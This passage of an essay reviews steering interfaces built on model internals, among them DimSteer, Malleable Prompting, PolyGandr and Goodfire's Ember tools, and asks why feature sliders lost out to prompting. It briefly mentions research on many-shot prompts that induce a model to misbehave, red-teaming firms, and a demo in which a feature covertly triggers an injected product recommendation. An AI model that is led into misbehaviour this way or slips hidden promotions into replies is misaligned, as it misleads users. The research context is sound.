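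All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One person wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, couldn't describe the effect, and was pleased to find a slider called "Dissonance". This is the best example in any of these studies of a control letting someone make a change they couldn't put into words. Other cases were more ordinary. A participant who wanted "more seriousness" in a message recognised "Formality" as what they had meant, but they already had a good prompt.

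A second, smaller test casts doubt on the figure of 15 out of 16. Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight other people the labels of DimSteer's 12 sliders for the four shared texts, next to 12 labels suggested by a commercial chatbot, GPT-5.6 Luna. They said they would have thought of DimSteer's labels themselves in 50 of 96 judgements, or 52%. Four labels appeared in both lists for the same text: enthusiasm and formality for an announcement, and urgency and directness for a message about a crash. Subtracting the published totals shows that all eight people said they would have thought of all four. They said the same in only 18 of the 64 judgements of DimSteer's other labels, or 28%.

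The two questions differ, and both ask people to imagine what they would have done before they saw the answer. The participants in the main study had also just used sliders that made their work easier, which may have made them generous. An earlier test by Mallavarapu and Gu avoided these problems. Eight people wrote down 245 changes they might want across 20 writing prompts, and about 73% of the directions the program found matched something on their lists. So most of the sliders seem to offer changes that people ask for, though a few may surprise them.

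In the main study, participants wrote a sentence or two about what they meant to change before they saw any sliders. Mallavarapu and Gu give examples from these notes but don't count how often participants then used a slider for something they hadn't written down. That count would have measured recognition directly.

### Sliders that leave the activations alone

People can get sliders with no access to activations at all. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, call their version Malleable Prompting. A user writes "a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", and the program turns "funny" into a slider and "3 paragraphs" into a counter. The counter just rewrites the prompt. The slider works on the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. At every step, the program runs the model both with and without the word "funny", then exaggerates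 or reduces the difference:

*log p(new) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]*

Suppose that "glitter" has a probability of 1% without "funny" and 4% with it, so "funny" multiplies the probability by 4. With the slider, *λ*, at 0, the probability is 1%, and at 1 it is the usual 4%. At 2, the program multiplies by 4 twice and gets 16%, before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The program uses subtraction as the font tool does, but it subtracts sets of word scores instead of positions in latent space.

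Twelve people used both Malleable Prompting's widgets and an ordinary chat to generate text with Qwen3-8B. They had to reproduce target versions of an email or an explanation, each with four required qualities, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. Raters who didn't know which interface had produced a text found that people achieved an average of 3.61 of the four qualities with the widgets and 3.31 with the chat. The gain is modest but just statistically significant, and it is better evidence than DimSteer's success ratings because participants didn't score their own texts.

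Participants said they liked sliders for matters of degree. One had asked the chatbot for something shorter and wanted half the length, but got one-fifth. Participants made 769 adjustments to their widgets, 86% of them to sliders. Still, eight of the 12 said they would prefer plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks.

The 12 participants rated Malleable Prompting much higher than the chat for discovering new preferences, at 6.00 out of 7 against 3.08. Mallavarapu and Gu attribute a similar benefit to showing people the variation inside the model. But here the new preferences came from suggestions that GPT-5.3 added to a bare prompt when the user clicked a star, a feature all 12 valued. Malleable Prompting also highlighted the words each control had affected and showed a map of earlier versions. The chat had none of these three features, so Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of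 the benefit came from the sliders.

A third tool, *PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), lets people choose what they want by looking at pictures instead of describing it in words. It spreads thousands of generated pictures over a map. The user marks a starting picture and two contrasting areas, such as younger and older faces, and a slider moves the starting picture along the difference between them. In one demonstration, ageing a woman's face eventually turned it into a man's, just as the smile vector had changed people's gender. Once they had noticed the problem, the researchers fixed it without labels by dragging different examples into the "young" group.

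PolyGandr has had one outside test, a 40-minute session with an engineer who designs kirigami, structures that unfold from a flat sheet with cuts in it. The map showed 20,000 four-sided shapes and did not use a trained generative model. The engineer found it useful for jumping between very different designs, but preferred to refine a design by dragging the corners of the shape directly instead of mixing it with its neighbours. One session can't establish much, but it suggests that people will stop using an indirect control once they can drag the object itself.

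### Are the sliders enough by themselves?

People may benefit from having a panel of sliders regardless of what drives them, and much of the evidence fits this explanation. Malleable Prompting doesn't touch the activations, yet its users also said it helped them discover new preferences. They also felt more in control than with the chat, which DimSteer's users did not reliably do. DimSteer's users praised not having to think of dimensions or write several prompts, but any well-chosen panel would spare them that work. In the label test, the eight participants marked 81 of the chatbot's 96 controls as ones that would be useful, and 78 of DimSteer's.

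The label test also contains the best evidence on the other side. People picked DimSteer's set of labels over the chatbot's in 21 of 32 comparisons. Among the labels that appeared in only one list, they judged DimSteer's both useful and unexpected 28 times out of 64, compared with 16 for the chatbot's. The variation among a model's own drafts may therefore yield some good ideas that a chatbot doesn't list. But the test involved only eight people, and none of them moved a slider.

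The mechanism behind a slider can also affect how well it works, at least on a small model. Zhang and colleagues compared their method, which does not edit activations, with writing a number into the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". A language model rated the results on a seven-point scale, on which a perfect slider would raise the rating by one point per step. Their method raised it by 0.61 points per step and the written number by 0.32. A larger model might follow the written number much more closely.

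The sceptic's case is unproven, but it is the simpler explanation of the savings in effort. The question is still open for the discovery of new ideas. Neither finding is evidence for sparse autoencoders in particular, since none of the sliders in these writing studies came from one. Sparse autoencoders' results in AxBench give no reason to expect that sliders built from them would have done better.

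An experiment could separate the explanations by giving everyone the same panel and changing only what lies behind it. It would vary where the labels come from and what happens when somebody moves a slider:

| Source of the labels | Slider edits the activations | Slider edits the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among 30 drafts | DimSteer's own directions | The label and a number go into the prompt |
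| Autoencoder features that vary most among the drafts | The features' directions | The label and a number go into the prompt |
| A chatbot's suggestions | Attribute vectors built from the labels | The label and a number go into the prompt |

Nearly everything needed for this experiment already exists. Researchers would have to use the same model throughout, make every version equally slow, and adjust the sliders' ranges so that their ends had equally visible effects. Participants shouldn't know which version they had. Two more groups would use a chat, one of them with three possible changes listed under each draft. If the chat with the list did as well as the sliders, the suggestions alone would be enough. If all the sliders did equally well and beat both chats, the benefit would come from having sliders, however they worked. If the sliders that edit activations did better than the others,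 that would show that editing activations helps. Comparing sliders based on features found inside the model with sliders based on other ideas would show whether looking inside the model yields better ideas.

A follow-up study would have people write down their intentions before seeing any controls, as the DimSteer study did, but would also count the changes that went beyond those intentions. Some tasks should have targets, so that raters could score the results against them without knowing the condition, as Zhang and colleagues' raters did. The study would also have to be larger. If 11 in 16 people really prefer sliders to a chat, it would need 55 to 60 participants to have a good chance of showing even that preference.

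Carter and Nielsen hoped that people would absorb an interface's concepts into their own thinking. A follow-up session some weeks later could test this by giving participants a chat window without the sliders. Someone who had absorbed "dissonance" would use the word in their messages.

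## What became of the tools after launch

By late 2026, several of the best-known tools had closed. Carter and Nielsen's long-term test of a tool was whether creators used it widely, and people can absorb a tool's concepts only if it stays available long enough for them to learn it.

| Tool | Public access in late 2026 | What else remains |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude (May 2024) | Ended after 24 hours | Anthropic's study |
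| Daujotas's image tool (2024) | Unclear whether the demo still runs | The autoencoder, free to download |
| Prism (June 2024) | Unclear whether the demo still runs | Lee's report |
| Goodfire's Llama 3 preview (September 2024) | Ended in February 2026 | Goodfire's write-up |
| Surkov and colleagues' image demo (2024) | Still advertised | The paper |
| Ember (December 2024) | Ended in February 2026 | The dictionaries, free to download |
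| Paint With Ember (May 2025) | Ended after February 2026 | The autoencoder, released as open source |
| Neuronpedia's steering page | Open and free | The site's code and data |

Lee's *Prism* report is still online, and in *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues still invite visitors to explore more than 20,000 features. Paint With Ember outlasted Goodfire's other public tools. It was still up in February 2026, when two Goodfire employees gave an interview for the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, but the conference page for Bissell's 2025 talk now lists it as retired.

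Someone who wants a feature slider for text today should probably start with Neuronpedia. It lists about 40 open-weight models, which anyone can download, but users can steer only some of them on the site. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, which is enough for someone who sends a message and compares two replies. A slider that updated the text once a second as the user dragged it would reach that limit in four minutes.

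### Goodfire's change of direction

In February 2026 Goodfire, which had built more of these tools than anyone else, added a one-line notice to its older posts that it had deprecated its "SAE demo interface and API". The notice gives no reason. That month Goodfire also announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and published an essay on "intentional design", its name for using knowledge of a model's internals to guide training.

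Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said in the podcast that the company had tried steering with its first API and found that it "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples.) Deng gave this as the reason for new research, not for closing the API. Her account is still strong evidence about how well the sliders worked, because it agrees with AxBench and comes from the company that was selling them.

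Goodfire had also found that features were often worse than expected at detecting things. Its usual detector is a probe, a small classifier that decides whether something, such as private information, is present in a text. A probe can use the model's activations, *x*, or the autoencoder's feature values, *f*:

*score from activations = w · x + b*

*score from features = u · f + c*

Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and *u* and the constants *b* and *c*. In many cases the probes on activations did better, which surprised Deng. This is less surprising given that the autoencoder computes *f* from *x*. The features can't contain information that the activations lack, and they lose whatever the reconstruction misses. They may still help when the training examples are poor, because a classifier given only a few active features has less noise to fit. Goodfire found such a case in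 its work for the Japanese retailer Rakuten, where a method based on features generalised best. Deng attributed this to noisy data and was "not down on SAEs at all".

Bissell described research by Goodfire colleagues and others that treats steering and prompting as nearly interchangeable. If a prompt contains many examples of a model misbehaving, the model may start to misbehave too. By steering the model at various strengths, the researchers could predict how many examples this would take. One of the podcast's hosts objected that the match can't be exact, because steering usually acts on one to three layers while a prompt affects them all. But if the match holds even roughly, a slider mostly gives people another way to get behaviour that a prompt could also produce, and its advantage would have to be ease of use.

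Goodfire was still steering models. In the podcast, Bissell asked Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, to find a bug in a large code base, then turned up a feature for Gen Z slang while it worked. The model's reasoning and replies switched to slang, but it kept using its software tools. The demonstration shows that steering can work on a very large model without obvious damage, although nobody checked whether the model had become worse at finding bugs. When the hosts asked what a business would use this for, Deng said that the product wasn't clear yet and that Goodfire did not want steering to be useful only for "stylistic things".

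Goodfire's next product was Silico, a platform on which an AI agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. When Silico launched in August 2026, Cognitive Revolution gave the price as $1,000 per user per month for businesses, and said that a research project with Goodfire's own engineers could cost a client more than a million dollars. Goodfire offers access on request, according to its *Build AI models the way you write software*. Customers still decide what to investigate but delegate much of the investigating to the agent, so Silico is less hands-on than a canvas where people drag concepts around.

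### The users on record

Rakuten is the best-documented user of Goodfire's technology, and its system doesn't require anyone to move a slider. According to Latent Space, the system checks customers' queries every day for private information so that Rakuten doesn't send it to outside companies. It has to mark the exact tokens to remove, in both English and Japanese. Rakuten couldn't train the system on real customer data, so it used synthetic examples and had to hope that the system would also work on real queries.

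When Ember launched, Goodfire also named two more specialists, Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, and Haize Labs, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. One of Goodfire's own examples was a financial sentiment classifier that used three features, "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was right 75% of the time. A demonstration by Bissell used a feature for drinks only as a trigger. When the feature became active while a model was writing about what to have with pizza, the program inserted a written instruction to recommend Coca-Cola.

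Independent developers also found features more useful for reading than for editing. *Tour the Latent Estate*, by enjalot, who makes a tool for exploring collections of text, describes a search bar that can filter a collection by feature. One demonstration uses a feature for dad jokes. This is close to Lee's heatmap idea. Another developer, re-n-y, trained autoencoders on image models and found a feature for the Getty Images watermark, because so many of the training pictures came from Getty. re-n-y was optimistic about using features to understand models and data but called them "still experimental" for editing images.

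Displays of a model's internals may also reach everyday users sooner than controls do. In *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) put a circular chart of a chatbot's internal traits beside the conversation and updated it at every turn. People who saw the chart were better at judging how the chatbot's behaviour was drifting. The chart only displayed the traits, so users couldn't damage a reply with it as they can with a slider.

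Carter and Nielsen also asked whether scientists would reach an understanding they could not have reached otherwise. The strongest candidate for such an understanding comes from Goodfire's work with Prima Mente, a start-up that studies brain diseases. In January 2026 Goodfire reported a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, found by examining what a biological model had learned. If the biomarkers are confirmed in patients, scientists would have gained new knowledge from inside a model, which no slider for text or images has given them. But interpretability specialists examined the model, and Bissell did not say how much they relied on sparse autoencoders, so the result is stronger evidence for studying models than for giving biologists a panel of features.

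The same is true of materials science. In 2025 Goodfire imagined people "painting" molecules much as they painted horses. In *Understand and debug your AI model*, it now advertises a diffusion model that is guided by feedback from its own internals instead of by a person painting, and that produces about 30% more usable candidate materials with this feedback.

### Artists and their text boxes

Goodfire's launch posts don't mention any artist who finished a picture with Paint With Ember or any writer who used Ember on a book. The company had good reason to mention one, since it named businesses from the day Ember opened, so heavy use by creators is unlikely. Some creators may still have used the published autoencoders privately, because anyone with a suitable graphics card can run them at home.

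Goodfire's notice includes no usage figures, so the closures don't show whether the tools were popular. A company may close a popular free tool because it costs money to run and brings none in, and a company whose clients may pay a million dollars for a project has little reason to maintain a paint program. Any creator who had come to rely on Ember or Paint With Ember lost it, and would now need to write code to get anything similar.

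For *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), Liu, Kwan and colleagues interviewed eight artists and hobbyists, surveyed 159 more, and watched 17 others make images. They did this between summer 2024 and summer 2025, when most of the feature tools were open. The survey was about learning to use image generators, with Midjourney and DALL·E among its examples, so it provides little evidence of how many people had tried feature tools.

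The interviews help explain the difficulties such tools faced. Participants tried a commercial image generator with a slider called "creativity strength", which sets how far the picture may depart from the user's sketch. One participant said it would be very helpful to know what the setting meant. Another didn't understand half the terms on the screen and typed into "the box that looks like it's for typing". If a slider with a plain English name confuses people, thousands of machine-written labels will confuse them more.

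Many of these artists learned by trial and error, and some of the 17 preferred it even after finding written guidance useful, because they felt guidance limited their creativity. A canvas where people can paint a concept and see what happens should suit them. In the survey, the most popular way to learn was from tutorials by outsiders such as YouTubers, followed closely by experimenting. But a tool needs users before outsiders make tutorials for it, and it has to stay online long enough for them to do so.

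Prompts also dominate among the tools that researchers consider innovative. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* covers 51 research systems and tools for practitioners, mostly from 2021 to 2025. The researchers started with 21 systems they knew, added 33 with the help of four earlier surveys, and removed three. Each system had to introduce a new way of interacting with a model and let people revise the result repeatedly. Users still interacted mostly through text prompts and image-space conditioning, which means giving the model something like a mask, a layout or a reference picture to follow.

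The survey counts designs, not users, so it can't show which tools people prefer. Another of its findings is more encouraging for the Distill view, because feature maps, the grids of internal activations that Paint With Ember also edited, were among the parts of the model that these systems changed most often. Designers do work with the internals of image models, but they tend to have users control them through a text box or a mask.

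### Why so few people took them up

Better prompting is the simplest and best-supported explanation. Goodfire's staff and the experimenters agree that written instructions gave better results than adjusting features, and chatbots have since become much better at following instructions. The DimSteer study suggests that people may still want sliders, but its sliders didn't come from an autoencoder.

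Weak control partly overlaps with the previous explanation. Style is the easiest thing to request in a sentence, so a control that is dependable only for style competes with prompting where prompting is strongest. Shawn Wang, one of the podcast's hosts, said that the public associates steering with Gen Z slang and the Golden Gate Bridge, and thought it was a huge stretch to get from there to an expert legal reasoner. Deng thought that more ambitious changes would need breakthroughs in how models learn.

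Closed models are an obstacle for outside toolmakers, but they can't fully explain what became of the tools. Anthropic had millions of labelled features for its own model in 2024 and offered the public one of them for a day. If feature sliders had clearly improved its chatbot, Anthropic could have added them without anyone else's permission. Access was less of an obstacle for image tools, since SDXL Turbo's weights were available and two teams had built canvases on it.

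The cost of training a new dictionary for each model explains less than one might expect. The podcast's other host, Vibhu Sapra, estimated it at thousands of dollars, and one researcher, David Chanin, has published autoencoders on Neuronpedia for Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and the smaller Olmo 3 model. Cost matters more for the largest models. Even if training were free, someone who had learned which of Llama's features make good prose would have to start again with the next model, whereas most of what they knew about writing prompts would carry over.

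The tools may also have had too little time. Ember was open for 14 months, and Paint With Ember for at least nine. Lee thought that good controls reward practice, and the history of Feynman's diagrams suggests that people may need time to adopt an unfamiliar notation. It is unknown what Ember's users would have done with five more years, but prompt-based tools spread quickly while these were open, so time alone can't explain the difference in adoption.

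The evidence suggests the main reason was that adjusting features controlled models less well than prompting did. Unlike closed weights or training costs, this explains the behaviour of companies that had the models, the money and the dictionaries. Goodfire's commercial interests probably affected when the tools closed, but the company could have sold a slider that clearly outperformed prompting.

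### The case for calling it a success in research

The outcome looks much better for people who study models. Goodfire released its Llama dictionaries in January 2025, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The dictionaries have outlasted Ember, the product that ran the accompanying examples. Newcomers now need other software, but Neuronpedia hosts the larger dictionary. In January 2026 Neuronpedia was adding Google DeepMind's second collection, which has more than 64 million items across ten Gemma 3 models. Alibaba has published a collection for its Qwen models.

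Open dictionaries also let critics such as Ronge and colleagues test claims about features, so the effort had some value even though illustrators didn't adopt the tools.

Neuronpedia's audience is far from the one Carter and Nielsen had in mind. It began as a game in which volunteers explained the parts of a model. Its founder then made "a significant pivot" towards specialists, according to Manifund's funding page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* says that it exists to accelerate interpretability research and has no plans to make money. Relying on donors, including Anthropic, protects it from the commercial pressures on Goodfire but leaves it dependent on what funders of research want.

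The tools have let interpretability researchers ask questions about models that nobody could have asked before. Since these researchers are scientists, the tools have arguably passed the scientific half of the 2017 test. But the number of published features doesn't show how much researchers have learned from them. The researchers are also using the tools to study models, whereas Carter and Nielsen hoped that people working on other subjects, such as type designers, would come to think differently about those subjects.

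Even researchers now divide their attention between sparse autoencoders and other methods. Most 2026 headlines on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, were about the other methods, and new autoencoders were often an additional item. In May, Neuronpedia introduced Natural Language Autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into written text. In November, it added 8.6 million neurons, the units that sparse autoencoders were supposed to improve on.
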